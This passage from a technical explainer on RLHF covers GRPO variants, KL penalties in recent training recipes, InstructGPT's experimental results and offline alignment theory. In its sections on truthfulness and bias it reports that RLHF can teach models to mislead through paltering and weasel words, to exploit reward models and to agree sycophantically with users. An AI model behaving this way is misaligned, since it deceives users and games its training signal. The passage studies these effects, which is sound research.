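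Dividing by the standard deviation also gives correct responses a larger advantage when they are rarer. Each correct response has an advantage of 1 if half the responses are correct, but 5.6 if only one of 32 is. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division to remove this bias, which makes it equivalent to RLOO up to a constant factor. Lambert points out that problems the model rarely solves then count for less, although a rare success may be the most useful thing to learn from. With either formula, the model learns nothing from a prompt when all its responses earn the same reward.

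Clipping individual tokens can also remove important ones from the update. A token that starts with a low probability can reach the limit after a small absolute change, even if it begins a crucial step of reasoning. Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO) therefore computes one ratio for the whole response, the geometric mean of the token ratios. This also matches the reward, which is given for the response as a whole.

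### Rewards checked by programs

The reward has changed more than the algorithm. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with a check, such as comparing a final answer with the known solution or running code against tests. The last stage of Tülu 3's training was a small run of this kind, on about 10,000 prompts. Lambert describes it as a precursor to reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem at length before answering.

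*GLM-5* (2026), a report on a Chinese open-weight model, describes a first stage of reinforcement learning that covers mathematics, science, code and problems that require tools. The policy writes 32 responses to each problem, and an automatic system marks each one right or wrong. The developers chose problems that their previous model, GLM-4.7, rarely or never solved but stronger models could, which avoids wasting computation on groups in which every response succeeds. The algorithm is based on GRPO, with clipping limits of 0.8 and 1.28, so a token's probability has more room to rise than to fall. The developers removed the KL penalty to speed up improvement.

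Lambert reports that training without a KL penalty is becoming common for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools. The recipes for Moonshot AI's Kimi models, from K2 to K3, use no KL penalty and no reference policy. One reason is that a reward based on checking the answer is much harder to exploit than a reward model's score, so the policy needs less protection from errors in the reward.

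Another reason is that training for agents tends to fail in a different way. One program usually generates the responses and another trains the model, and the two can compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. Long tasks make this worse, because the policy may change several times before a response is finished. GLM-5's developers therefore ignore tokens whose two probabilities differ by more than a factor of two. In TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, instability grew once tasks passed ten turns and was absent below five. A small KL penalty made the collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so Lambert and the other developers set the penalty's coefficient, β, to 0.

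Dropping the KL penalty removes the incentive to keep a variety of correct answers. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. With the penalty, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so a correct solution that was twice as common as another stays twice as common. Without it, a policy that always writes the same correct solution scores as well as one that writes many different ones.

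The policy may still stay fairly close to where it started. Lambert cites experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, who found that training on a model's own samples tends to reach solutions that diverge little from the original model, even when other good solutions exist. Developers can also keep measuring the divergence without penalizing it, and an extremely large value usually indicates a bug.

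Programs can't check most of what InstructGPT's customers asked for, such as stories. GLM-5's later training stage for general use, which covers writing, translation, role-play and emotional support, combines rewards from rules, reward models that output a score, and generative reward models. Rules are precise but apply only to what a rule can express. Reward models that output a score give a steadier signal than generative ones but are easier to exploit. The developers also included responses written by human experts, because training only on model-generated text led to wordy, formulaic prose.

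### What remains of the 2022 objective

| Component | InstructGPT (2022) | GLM-5's reasoning stage (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Reward model fitted to human rankings | Automatic verdict of right or wrong |
| Baseline for the advantage | Value network | Average of 32 responses |
| Clipping range | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.28 |
| Penalty for leaving the reference policy | β = 0.02 | None |

Developers still train the policy to raise the average reward of its own sampled responses, which is the first term of the objective. They also still use clipping or something similar to limit how far the policy moves from the one that wrote the responses. The pretraining term was more temporary, and Lambert groups it with fixes that developers add to stabilize one system and remove in the next.

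The KL penalty towards a fixed reference survives in some recipes. Open-instruct, the public training code used for the OLMo models, has a fixed β of 0.05, although its developers have also run it with β set to 0. In other systems, the mathematics of the penalty survives with a different anchor. Huang and colleagues analyse a loss associated with the Kimi models that replaces the reference policy with the current policy, π_t. By the same derivation as before, the best next policy is proportional to π_t(y|x) · exp(η · r(x, y)), where η plays the role of 1/β. Taking logarithms gives

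(1/η) · ln[π(y|x)/π_t(y|x)] = r(x, y) − b(x),

where b(x) is the same for all responses to a prompt. Training can then minimize the squared difference between the two sides, which turns reinforcement learning into a regression problem. The penalty restrains each step but doesn't tie the policy to any original model.

GLM-5's final stage uses a KL penalty as its entire training signal. Training on one skill after another had weakened some of the earlier ones, so the developers used the final models from previous stages as teachers. The model in training generates a response, and each token's advantage is ln π_teacher − ln π, its log probability under the teacher minus its log probability under the model in training. This is InstructGPT's per-token KL penalty with the sign reversed and a teacher in place of the SFT model. According to Lambert, the recipes for Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 and NVIDIA's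 Nemotron 3 Ultra use related methods to merge several specialized teachers into one model.

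## What the InstructGPT experiments found

Ouyang and colleagues evaluated their models mainly by having labelers choose between responses. They trained versions with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters and tested them on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. For each model, they reported how often labelers preferred its responses to those of the 175-billion-parameter supervised baseline, which they chose for comparison because it performed near the middle of the group. The results are for research models, and the versions OpenAI deployed used the same human feedback but a slightly different training method.

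### Preference results

The researchers compared InstructGPT with several other 175-billion-parameter models. One was GPT-3 with a prefix of worked examples that prompted it to follow instructions. Two of the researchers each spent an hour writing candidate prefixes, and the team used the prefix with the highest reward-model score. Two other models were versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned on about a million examples each, one from FLAN and the other from T0, which are collections of public language tasks rewritten as instructions.

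| Model compared with 175B InstructGPT | How often labelers preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85 ± 3% |
| GPT-3 with worked examples | 71 ± 4% |
| Supervised baseline | 73.4 ± 2% |
| GPT-3 tuned on FLAN | 78 ± 4% |
| GPT-3 tuned on T0 | 79 ± 4% |

Prompting GPT-3 with worked examples closed about half of its reward gap with InstructGPT, without any additional training. Under the Bradley-Terry model, InstructGPT's 85% win rate against GPT-3 implies a reward gap of 1.73, and its 71% win rate against prompted GPT-3 implies a gap of 0.90. The paper's other comparisons ranked prompted GPT-3 below the supervised baseline, although the two seem level in the table, where their margins of error overlap.

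Labelers also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had the worked examples. The small model was better at doing what customers asked, on requests that often didn't need the larger model's knowledge, but it wasn't more capable in general. Without worked examples, it scored 55% and GPT-3 scored 78% on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage.

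Two checks make the preference results more convincing. Labelers who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had. Because prompts written for InstructGPT might put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, the researchers also repeated the test on prompts customers had written for GPT-3. The results were similar, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse.

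### Which parts of the training helped

The 73.4% win rate over the supervised baseline is the best evidence that the second and third steps of the pipeline add something. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from the comparison data and how much from reinforcement learning, because InstructGPT used both, while the baseline used no reinforcement learning and used the comparison data only through the reward model that selected its final version. To separate the two effects, the researchers could have sampled several responses from the supervised model and kept the one with the highest reward, or fine-tuned on the responses that labelers ranked first. They mentioned imitating a subset of the comparison data as a possible alternative but reported no such experiment.

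Customers also wrote all the test prompts and all the prompts used for PPO, but only 11% of those used for supervised fine-tuning. Some of InstructGPT's advantage over the supervised baseline may therefore come from training on prompts like those in the test. A supervised model trained on demonstrations for the PPO prompts would have been a fairer comparison, but labelers would have had to write about 31,000 more responses.

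The FLAN and T0 results mostly reflect the choice of training tasks. The supervised baseline was also trained without reinforcement learning, yet labelers preferred it to the FLAN model about 70% of the time and to the T0 model about 73% of the time. By this measure, replacing the public datasets with labelers' demonstrations helped about as much as everything InstructGPT added to the baseline. The baseline had only about 13,000 demonstrations, so the quantity of data can't explain its advantage. Ouyang and colleagues pointed out that public datasets favor tasks with easily scored answers, such as classification and question answering. Most customer requests were for open-ended writing or brainstorming.

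### Truthfulness

On tasks where the response should use only information in the prompt, such as summarization, labelers found invented content in 21% of InstructGPT's responses and 41% of GPT-3's. The researchers also tested the models on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, such as the claim that coughing can stop a heart attack. They reported that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3.

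The automatic scores on TruthfulQA suggest that most of this gain came after supervised fine-tuning. At 175 billion parameters, the share of answers that were both true and informative was 25% for GPT-3, 27% for the supervised baseline, 75% for PPO and 69% for PPO-ptx, the variant with the pretraining term. The baseline gave more true answers than GPT-3 (52% against 28%), but many of them were uninformative. The researchers acknowledged that the automatic metrics overstated PPO's gains. In human ratings, the improvement was small but statistically significant, though the 1.3-billion-parameter PPO-ptx model did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size.

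Later experiments don't support the claim that RLHF generally makes models more truthful. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, trained four open models with up to 7 billion parameters on Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness data. They tested the models before fine-tuning, after supervised fine-tuning, and after either PPO or DPO. Accuracy on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA fell by 25% on average, mostly because of supervised fine-tuning. In that step, the models learned to imitate the preferred responses in the comparison data, and those responses were generated by a language model. InstructGPT learned to imitate answers written by people. The two results are therefore compatible, and the choice of data may explain much of the difference between them.

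The results in *TruthRL* (2025) are closer to the original finding. In its experiments, supervised fine-tuning raised both accuracy and hallucination. Models trained with RLHF were substantially more truthful but still did not balance accuracy and hallucination well. A reward designed to favor truthful answers and appropriate abstentions worked better.

Rewarding a model for people's approval can also teach it to mislead. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. On a benchmark of marketplace conversations, RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to create a false impression). InstructGPT's evaluations could easily have missed paltering, because a response can mislead without containing an invented fact.

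Developers can reduce hallucination by changing the preference data. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, labeled responses as factual or not and swapped the preferred and rejected responses wherever the preferred one was less factual. They also gave more weight to pairs that differed in factuality. On the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, their version of DPO reduced the hallucination rate from 42.4% to 8.4%.

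Replacing human preferences with checks on final answers doesn't solve the problem either. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) found much higher hallucination rates on TruthfulQA and two other benchmarks after large-scale reinforcement learning or training on long reasoning traces. These checks give the same reward to sound reasoning and to invented steps that happen to lead to the correct answer.

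### Toxicity and bias

When the prompt asked for a respectful response, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings that can lead to offensive text. Without that instruction, the two models were about equally toxic. Training had made InstructGPT better at following instructions, including harmful ones. When the prompt asked for biased and offensive language, the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT had an average toxicity score of 0.40, compared with 0.29 for GPT-3.

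The supervised baseline was the least toxic model in human ratings, but labelers liked its continuations least, possibly because they were very short or degenerate. Low toxicity alone is therefore a poor measure of response quality.

Li and colleagues also found almost no net change in toxicity. Toxicity rose slightly after supervised fine-tuning, possibly because the model was trained to imitate all the preferred responses, 5.7% of which were highly toxic. It fell again after PPO and DPO, possibly because these methods train on the contrast between preferred and rejected responses, and the preferred ones were less toxic on average.

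To measure bias, Ouyang and colleagues used pairs of sentences that differ only in a detail such as a pronoun or a name. They calculated the entropy of the model's probabilities for the two sentences, which is 1 bit for an even split and 0 when the model is certain, so lower entropy counts as more bias. On CrowS-Pairs, a set of 1,508 such pairs, InstructGPT showed no improvement over GPT-3, scoring 0.413 against 0.410. With an instruction to be respectful, InstructGPT's score fell to 0.243, equivalent to a split of about 96 to 4. But a strong preference for the less stereotypical sentence also counts as bias under this metric, and the researchers found that the instructed models were more certain whether or not their choices were stereotypical.

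Li and colleagues measured bias more directly by asking models whether they agreed with 1,152 stereotypical statements. Agreement rose from below 40% to above 80% after RLHF, again mostly because of supervised fine-tuning. The researchers suspected that training for helpfulness had made the models more likely to agree with whatever a user said. Moral judgement improved, however. The models failed to recognize 57% of wrong actions before RLHF and about 40% afterwards.

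### Mistakes that remained

InstructGPT often accepted false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories, including that a sock might help the brain leave its meditative state, and then added that no hard evidence supported them. Ouyang and colleagues thought the training data contained too few prompts with false premises. The model also hedged on simple questions, such as the one about the pumpkin and the cannonball, and did worse on requests with several constraints, such as a list of ten films made in the 1930s and set in France. The researchers expected that deliberately collecting prompts that exposed the false-premise and hedging errors would greatly reduce them.

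The researchers thought InstructGPT's greatest limitation was that it followed harmful instructions. When a prompt asked how to steal from a grocery store, GPT-3 produced more questions of the same sort, while InstructGPT gave advice. It did so because the training instructions put helpfulness to the user first.

InstructGPT also followed instructions of kinds that were rare in training. It could answer questions about computer code and write a story in French, although its training data was almost all in English. It sometimes replied in English to requests in other languages, such as a Swedish prompt for a story about a frog. The prompts were hand-picked, so these examples show that InstructGPT could do such tasks but not how reliably.

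### The alignment tax

PPO made the model worse at several tasks that customers' prompts rarely involved. Ouyang and colleagues called this an alignment tax, meaning a loss of other abilities caused by alignment. They worried that a high tax would encourage developers to use more capable but less aligned models.

The table shows scores for the 175-billion-parameter models. Higher scores are better. SQuADv2 and DROP test reading comprehension, and DROP also requires steps such as counting or comparing numbers. "With examples" means the prompt included worked examples.

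| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Supervised baseline | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, no examples | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuADv2, with examples | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, no examples | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP, with examples | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag, no examples | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| HellaSwag, with examples | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
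| French to English, no examples | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| French to English, with examples | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

The pretraining term recovered most of the losses when the prompt contained examples, and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's. It barely helped on DROP without examples, where the supervised baseline had already lost almost as much as PPO. Some of these losses may reflect a change in style. SQuADv2 and DROP are scored by word overlap with the expected answer, so a correct full-sentence answer can score lower than a correct two-word answer.

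Increasing the KL coefficient β worked less well, since the penalty applies only to customers' prompts. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, a β of 2.0 sharply reduced the reward without fully restoring the SQuADv2 and DROP scores. Using pretrained GPT-3 as the reference policy instead of the supervised model gave similar results, so the choice of reference doesn't explain the failure.

The pretraining term also had drawbacks. On the smallest model, it reduced the share of true and informative TruthfulQA answers from 52% to 29% by the automatic metric. Ouyang and colleagues warned that pretraining data could bring back undesirable behavior, and suggested filtering it for toxic content. The term's benefit to benchmark scores also faded as training continued. When they doubled the length of training for the smallest model, its SQuADv2 and DROP scores started above GPT-3's and ended slightly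 below.

### Forgetting in newer models

Newer models still show an alignment tax, but it is usually modest. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to individual questions before and after training, because an unchanged average can hide equal numbers of losses and gains. It also corrected for lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests. Instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting, mostly severely on questions about culture and general knowledge, but it also brought substantial gains in mathematics. Larger models forgot less. A newly wrong answer doesn't prove that the model has lost the knowledge, since it may only have become less likely to give the right answer to that prompt.

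Recent experiments suggest that supervised fine-tuning causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters on one task and tested them on others. Reinforcement learning improved the target task without noticeable losses elsewhere, while supervised fine-tuning improved it at the expense of other abilities. The difference came from training on the model's own responses, and the KL penalty had little effect in most cases. Supervised fine-tuning also caused much less forgetting when the researchers generated new training responses from the latest model at the start of each epoch. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) likewise found that reinforcement learning applied directly to a pretrained model affected its general abilities least.

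Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, proposed that forgetting depends on how far training moves the model from its starting point, measured by KL divergence on the new task. This divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among their language models. In a small image-classification experiment, they built a supervised dataset whose labels required the least possible divergence, and training on it caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

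InstructGPT's results don't fit well with the finding that reinforcement learning causes little forgetting. PPO scored far below the supervised baseline on SQuADv2 and translation, and some losses remained even with a β large enough to keep the policy close to GPT-3 on customers' prompts. One likely reason is that the rewards differed. Chen, Shenfeld and their colleagues rewarded correct answers, which a model can often produce with small changes. InstructGPT was trained towards a learned score for human approval, which could keep rewarding changes in style long after the response was good enough. The finding is therefore better established for tasks with checkable answers than for RLHF.

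The size of the alignment tax also depends on which model the trained one is compared with. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) defines forgetting as the drop in average benchmark score from the reference policy to the trained one. If the reference is a supervised model, this measure leaves out any loss from supervised fine-tuning. On DROP with no examples in the prompt, InstructGPT scored 12.3 points lower than GPT-3 but only 0.6 lower than the supervised baseline.

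Studies have confirmed that reusing pretraining data preserves earlier abilities, but their results differ on whether it harms performance on the new task. In *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026), adding pretraining text during reinforcement learning improved predictions of held-out pretraining text in all eight configurations, but usually made reasoning worse. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that it can also improve performance on the new task. With a 150-million-parameter model, mixing general web text into fine-tuning was as effective as using up to 1.87 times as much task data. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, mixing in general data improved web navigation by up to 4.5% and question answering in Basque by 2%. The benefit was greatest when pretraining had included little data similar to the new task's.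 This may explain why reasoning, which is common in current training data, did not benefit in the first paper. Kotha and Liang report that developers rarely mix in general data during supervised fine-tuning because they don't expect it to help the target task.

### Compute

Training the 175-billion-parameter supervised model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, and training the PPO-ptx model took 60. A petaflop/s-day is the amount of computation a machine does in a day at 10¹⁵ operations per second. GPT-3's pretraining had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days, so the two later stages added about 1.8%. That figure excludes the labelers' time and the experimental runs, but the researchers said the total cost including both was still a fraction of GPT-3's.

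Labelers preferred even the smallest InstructGPT to the largest GPT-3, so Ouyang and colleagues concluded that investing more in alignment was then a better use of money than training larger models, at least for their customers' requests. Alignment cost little at the time but costs more now. Harmon and colleagues describe current training after pretraining as a sequence of many steps, often with as much data as early pretraining runs.

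## The pipeline restated as a mathematical problem

InstructGPT's results come from one company using one dataset. To find out how much data RLHF needs in general, or whether another method could do better with the same data, theorists study a simplified version of the pipeline. They leave out the labelers' instructions, PPO's settings and the pretraining term, take the supervised model as given, and ask how good a policy any method could learn from n human comparisons.

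### The offline alignment problem

Huang and colleagues, in their 2025 critique of the KL penalty, build the preference dataset D by repeating three steps n times:

1. Draw a prompt x from a fixed distribution ρ.
2. Draw two responses to x independently from the reference policy π_ref.
3. Have a person choose between them, with the probabilities that the Bradley-Terry model gives for a true reward r*(x, y) between 0 and some maximum R_max.

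The learner knows D and π_ref but can't ask for more labels. It has to find a policy π̂ with

J(π_c) − J(π̂) ≤ ε, where J(π) = E[r*(x, y)].

J averages over prompts from ρ and responses from the policy. Unlike the objective that PPO maximizes, J uses the true reward and has no KL penalty. The comparator π_c can be any policy, such as the best possible one or π_ref.

Suppose the rewards in the earlier moon-landing example are the true ones. The clear explanation has a reward of 2. π_ref writes it 10% of the time and writes the vague explanation 20% of the time. If the comparator always writes the clear explanation and ε is 0.1, the learned policy must have an average reward of at least 1.9. There is little data to learn this from, since only 19% of the sampled pairs include the clear explanation and only 4% compare it with the vague one.

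The definition leaves the comparator open because a dataset can't support a guarantee of matching every policy. If π_ref almost never writes the clear explanation, the comparisons provide very little information about how much people like it, and guaranteeing a match with a policy that always writes it would require an enormous dataset. A theorem can still guarantee a match with policies whose responses appear in the data.

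The setup limits r* because very large reward gaps are hard to measure. At a gap of 10, people choose the worse response about once in 22,000 comparisons, and at a gap of 12 about once in 163,000. A dataset of ordinary size would look the same in both cases.

The learner may compute π̂ from D by any method. It can fit a reward model and run PPO, or it can use DPO, so theorists can compare the two as solutions to the same problem.

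### Why a whole response counts as one action

Theorists call this kind of problem a contextual bandit. In a bandit problem, each choice earns one reward and has no effect on later rounds. The context here is the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues described their PPO setup as a "bandit environment".

A whole response can be treated as one action, even though a language model chooses each token separately. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) justify this in *The Importance of Online Data* by pointing out that the process has no outside randomness. After the model writes "People", its next input is always the prompt followed by "People", whereas a robot that tries to take a step may slip. A rule for choosing each token is therefore equivalent to a probability distribution over complete responses. Treating the response as one action excludes no policies, but it leaves the learner with an enormous number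 of possible actions.

The argument fails when something does intervene, such as a tool result that an agent has to react to. Zhu and colleagues extended their analysis to this case. A person compares two whole sequences of steps from the same starting point, and the choice depends on the sum of the rewards along each. The error bound keeps the same form. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) also uses offline Bradley-Terry comparisons but allows the overall score to be something other than a sum. According to the paper, learning from outcomes alone may then be statistically intractable.

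### How InstructGPT differed

| | Formal problem | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Responses per prompt | Two | Four to nine |
| Source of the responses | π_ref alone | Several supervised models and some PPO policies |
| Pairs | Independent | Up to 36 from one ranking |
| Ties | Impossible | Allowed, then dropped |
| Prompts | One distribution for the comparisons and for judging the policy | 33,207 for the reward model, a fifth of them written by labelers; about 31,000 for PPO, all from customers |
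| Rounds of labeling | One | Repeatable, with some comparisons of PPO policies' responses |

The theorems change little when the data are rankings instead of pairs. The convergence proof by Zhu and colleagues covers InstructGPT's pairwise loss and allows the responses to come from any joint distribution. But n in their bound is the number of rankings, so treating the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine responses as independent would understate the error bound by a factor of six.

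Independence between rankings is harder to defend. About 40 labelers covered 33,207 prompts, or roughly 800 each if they shared the work evenly. If one of them always favors long answers, that preference affects all 800 of their rankings, and collecting more rankings from the same 40 people won't average it out. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) uses two labels for each comparison and allows them to depend on each other in any way, but it still assumes that different comparisons are independent.

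Latham and Moharrami note that the reward can be estimated from responses drawn from any fixed design that covers the relevant features well enough, so the responses can come from a mixture of models. Guarantees about the final policy also depend on how often the dataset contains the responses that this policy favors. If π_ref wrote all the responses, its probabilities determine how often those responses appear. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) points out that several recent analyses assume π_ref wrote all the responses. No single model wrote all of InstructGPT's data, so a theorem with this assumption would measure coverage against the wrong policy.

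Repeating the second and third steps is a bigger departure from the offline problem, because the design is no longer fixed. Earlier labels shape the PPO policy, and labelers then compare that policy's responses. Proofs that assume a dataset collected in advance don't carry over directly. Only a minority of InstructGPT's comparisons came from this repetition, so the offline problem is still a fair approximation of the project.

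The difference between the prompt sets probably mattered least. Customers wrote 80% of the prompts in the reward model's comparison data and all of the prompts in PPO training. If the customer prompts in both sets had the same mix of requests, each type of request was only 1.25 times as common in PPO training as in the comparison data.

Dropping ties can distort the scale of the rewards. Suppose people's impressions of two responses vary between readings as Bradley-Terry implies, and they declare a tie whenever the impressions differ by less than 1. For two responses with a true gap of 1, the remaining choices favor the better response 81% of the time instead of 73%, so the fitted gap is 1.43. The order of the responses stays correct, but the larger gaps act like a smaller β and move the policy further from the reference.

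A wrong assumption about how people choose does more damage than any of these differences, because extra data can't fix it. If no reward function in the learner's class matches people's choices, some error may remain however large n gets. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) studies rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features. When the true reward doesn't have this form, the paper's bound for RLHF gains a constant term that doesn't shrink with more data. InstructGPT's reward model could represent far more than a weighted sum, but it couldn't represent cyclic preferences.

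### Two meanings of "offline"

Huang and colleagues call InstructGPT's method offline because all the human labels exist before policy training starts. Song and colleagues agree about what the method does, but call it online because PPO keeps generating new responses from the current policy and scoring them with the reward model.

| Method | New responses during policy training | New human labels | Term based on labels | Term based on responses |
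|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on a stored dataset | No | No | Offline | Offline |
| PPO with a fixed reward model | Yes | No | Offline | Online |
| Repeated rounds of human comparison | Yes | Yes | Online | Online |

Song and colleagues use their definition to compare PPO with DPO. Measuring the KL penalty requires sampling from the policy being trained, which PPO does throughout training and ordinary DPO never does.

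The definition based on labels is better suited to studying what a learner can infer from a dataset. The new responses PPO samples add no information about human preferences, because the reward model scores them and everything it has learned about those preferences came from D. With unlimited computing power, the learner could compute the best policy for that reward model without sampling.

The early Pong experiment, in which all the comparisons came at the start, shows the difference. The system kept playing new games, so it was online by Song's definition, but nobody corrected the reward as it played.

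Most theoretical papers use the definition based on labels. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, calls learning offline when it uses a fixed log of comparisons between the reference policy's responses, and online when each round's comparisons come from the latest policy. Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*.

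### True reward and penalized reward

Papers that share this setup can still disagree about what counts as success. Huang and colleagues judge a policy by its true reward, J(π). Song and colleagues subtract the KL penalty and judge it by

J_β(π) = J(π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Both papers write J for their own criterion, which makes their theorems easy to confuse.

True reward and penalized reward can rank policies in opposite orders. In the moon-landing example with β = 1, the policy that maximizes the penalized reward J_β has a true reward of 1.02, which is 0.98 below the maximum of 2. The policy that always writes the clear explanation reaches that maximum, but its penalty of 2.30 leaves its penalized reward 0.99 below the best possible.

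A guarantee about penalized reward does imply something about true reward. Let π_best be the policy with the highest true reward and π* the one with the highest penalized reward. Since J_β(π_best) can't exceed J_β(π*), and a KL divergence can't be negative,

J(π_best) − J(π) ≤ [J_β(π*) − J_β(π)] + β · KL(π_best ‖ π_ref).

Nika and colleagues include this last term in their bounds for both RLHF and DPO, because both methods target the penalized objective. The term can be large even when β is small. Suppose the best response has 100 tokens and the reference policy gives each token a probability of 0.5. A policy that always writes this response has a divergence of 69 nats from the reference policy, so at InstructGPT's β of 0.02 the term is about 1.4 points of reward.

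The choice of criterion also changes how fast the error appears to shrink as data grows. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, note that in analyses of true reward, a learner needs a number of samples proportional to at least 1/ε² to reach error ε. They prove that about 1/ε is enough for penalized reward, given suitable data. Cutting the error by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as much data under the first criterion and ten times as much under the second.

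Penalized reward is less sensitive to errors in the reward estimates because the policy that maximizes it changes smoothly with them. Suppose the reward model scores the clear explanation 1.8 instead of 2. At β = 1, the resulting policy loses 0.0045 of penalized reward. With a score of 1.9 it loses 0.0011, so halving the error cuts the loss to about a quarter. Errors in the reward shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so the loss, which is roughly proportional to their square, shrinks in proportion to 1/n. In contrast, when two responses have nearly equal scores, a tiny error can make a policy that always picks the top-scoring response switch completely from one to the other.

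This advantage disappears when the goal is true reward. To bring the extra term β · KL(π_best ‖ π_ref) below ε, the learner must make β proportional to ε. The bound for penalized reward is proportional to 1/(βn), so keeping it below ε takes about 1/(βε) samples, which is again of order 1/ε².

Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, studied a small version of the problem in which the learner sees noisy rewards for a limited set of prompts and responses. They found that the error shrinks as 1/n only when the penalty is strong enough for the amount of data. With a weaker penalty, it shrinks as 1/√n, even though the criterion includes the penalty. Ignoring logarithms and constants, the 1/n rate requires n to exceed 1/β², which is 2,500 at β = 0.02, times a factor that grows with the number of prompts and responses.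 Language models have so many possible responses that this factor is far too large for the result to apply directly.

A bound with a fast rate can still be useless if its constant is too large. Ji and colleagues list an earlier 1/n bound for the plain method, which optimizes the fitted reward without modification. The bound contains a factor of exp(1/β), which is about 5 × 10²¹ at InstructGPT's setting of β.

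Kang argues that these rates look pessimistic beside RLHF's practical success because penalized reward is too strict a criterion. A policy is optimal under it only if it reproduces the optimal probability of every response. A developer who uses the reward model to pick one response needs only the top-ranked one to be right. Kang therefore measures the true reward lost by choosing the reward model's top-ranked response, and calls this temperature-zero regret. It falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, so about log(1/ε) comparisons are enough to reduce it to ε.

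The result is consistent with the 1/ε² requirement, which describes the worst case, where the two best responses may be nearly tied. Kang rules this out by assuming that the best response to every prompt beats all the others by at least a fixed margin. The defense is that users can't reliably notice very small differences. The assumption is reasonable for a shortlist of distinct candidates but implausible for all possible texts, where the best answer has countless near-copies that differ by a comma or a synonym. Finding the top-ranked text among all possible texts would also be impossible in practice, so developers who select by reward choose from a small sample.

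### Variants of the problem

Because the problem has so few parts, researchers can change one and see how the guarantees change. Wu and colleagues changed the labels to protect labelers who may be unwilling, or legally unable, to reveal their choices. Each label is randomly flipped with a known probability before the developer sees it. If a quarter of the labels flip, a pair that people would decide 73% to 27% appears in the data as 62% to 38%. The learner corrects for this when fitting the reward model, but needs more data. If each label stays unflipped with probability α, then n private labels are equivalent to only (2α − 1)² · n ordinary ones. With α = 0.75, the developer needs four times as many. The error in penalized reward still shrinks as 1/n, whereas earlier work on private labels, which used true reward, had obtained 1/√n.

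Latham and Moharrami present their problem as an extension of the InstructGPT setup that adds a second group of people. Both groups label every pair, which gives two rewards, r_1 for the main users and r_2 for a group that the developer wants to protect. The policy should maximize r_1 minus the KL penalty while keeping the average of r_2 from falling below a set minimum. The solution has the same form as in the single-reward problem, with r_1 + λ · r_2 as the reward. The multiplier λ sets the weight on r_2, and the learner raises it until the protected group's average reaches the minimum. The same method extends to several constraints at once.

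Comparisons don't fix a reward's zero point. This doesn't affect ordinary RLHF, but it matters when the protected group's average reward must meet a minimum, because adding a constant to r_2 can move that average above or below the threshold without contradicting the data. The developer must either fix the zero point by some other means or require an improvement over the reference policy, for which the constant cancels. The guarantee also covers only the average over prompts, so a policy can satisfy it and still treat the protected group badly on particular requests.

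Kang's work on personalization, which gives each user a separate reward, quantifies how user variety affects the speed of learning. Success again means identifying the top response, now for each user. If the users are varied enough, about log(1/ε) comparisons suffice, as in the problem with one reward. If they aren't, Kang proves that in the online version the total loss of every learner in a broad class keeps growing at least logarithmically with the number of rounds.

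## Reward overoptimization and data coverage

A developer wants a policy with a high true reward r*, but can only train against the fitted reward r̂. The two usually rise together at first, but with further training r̂ can keep rising while r* falls. Researchers call this overoptimization. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

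### Measuring it without people

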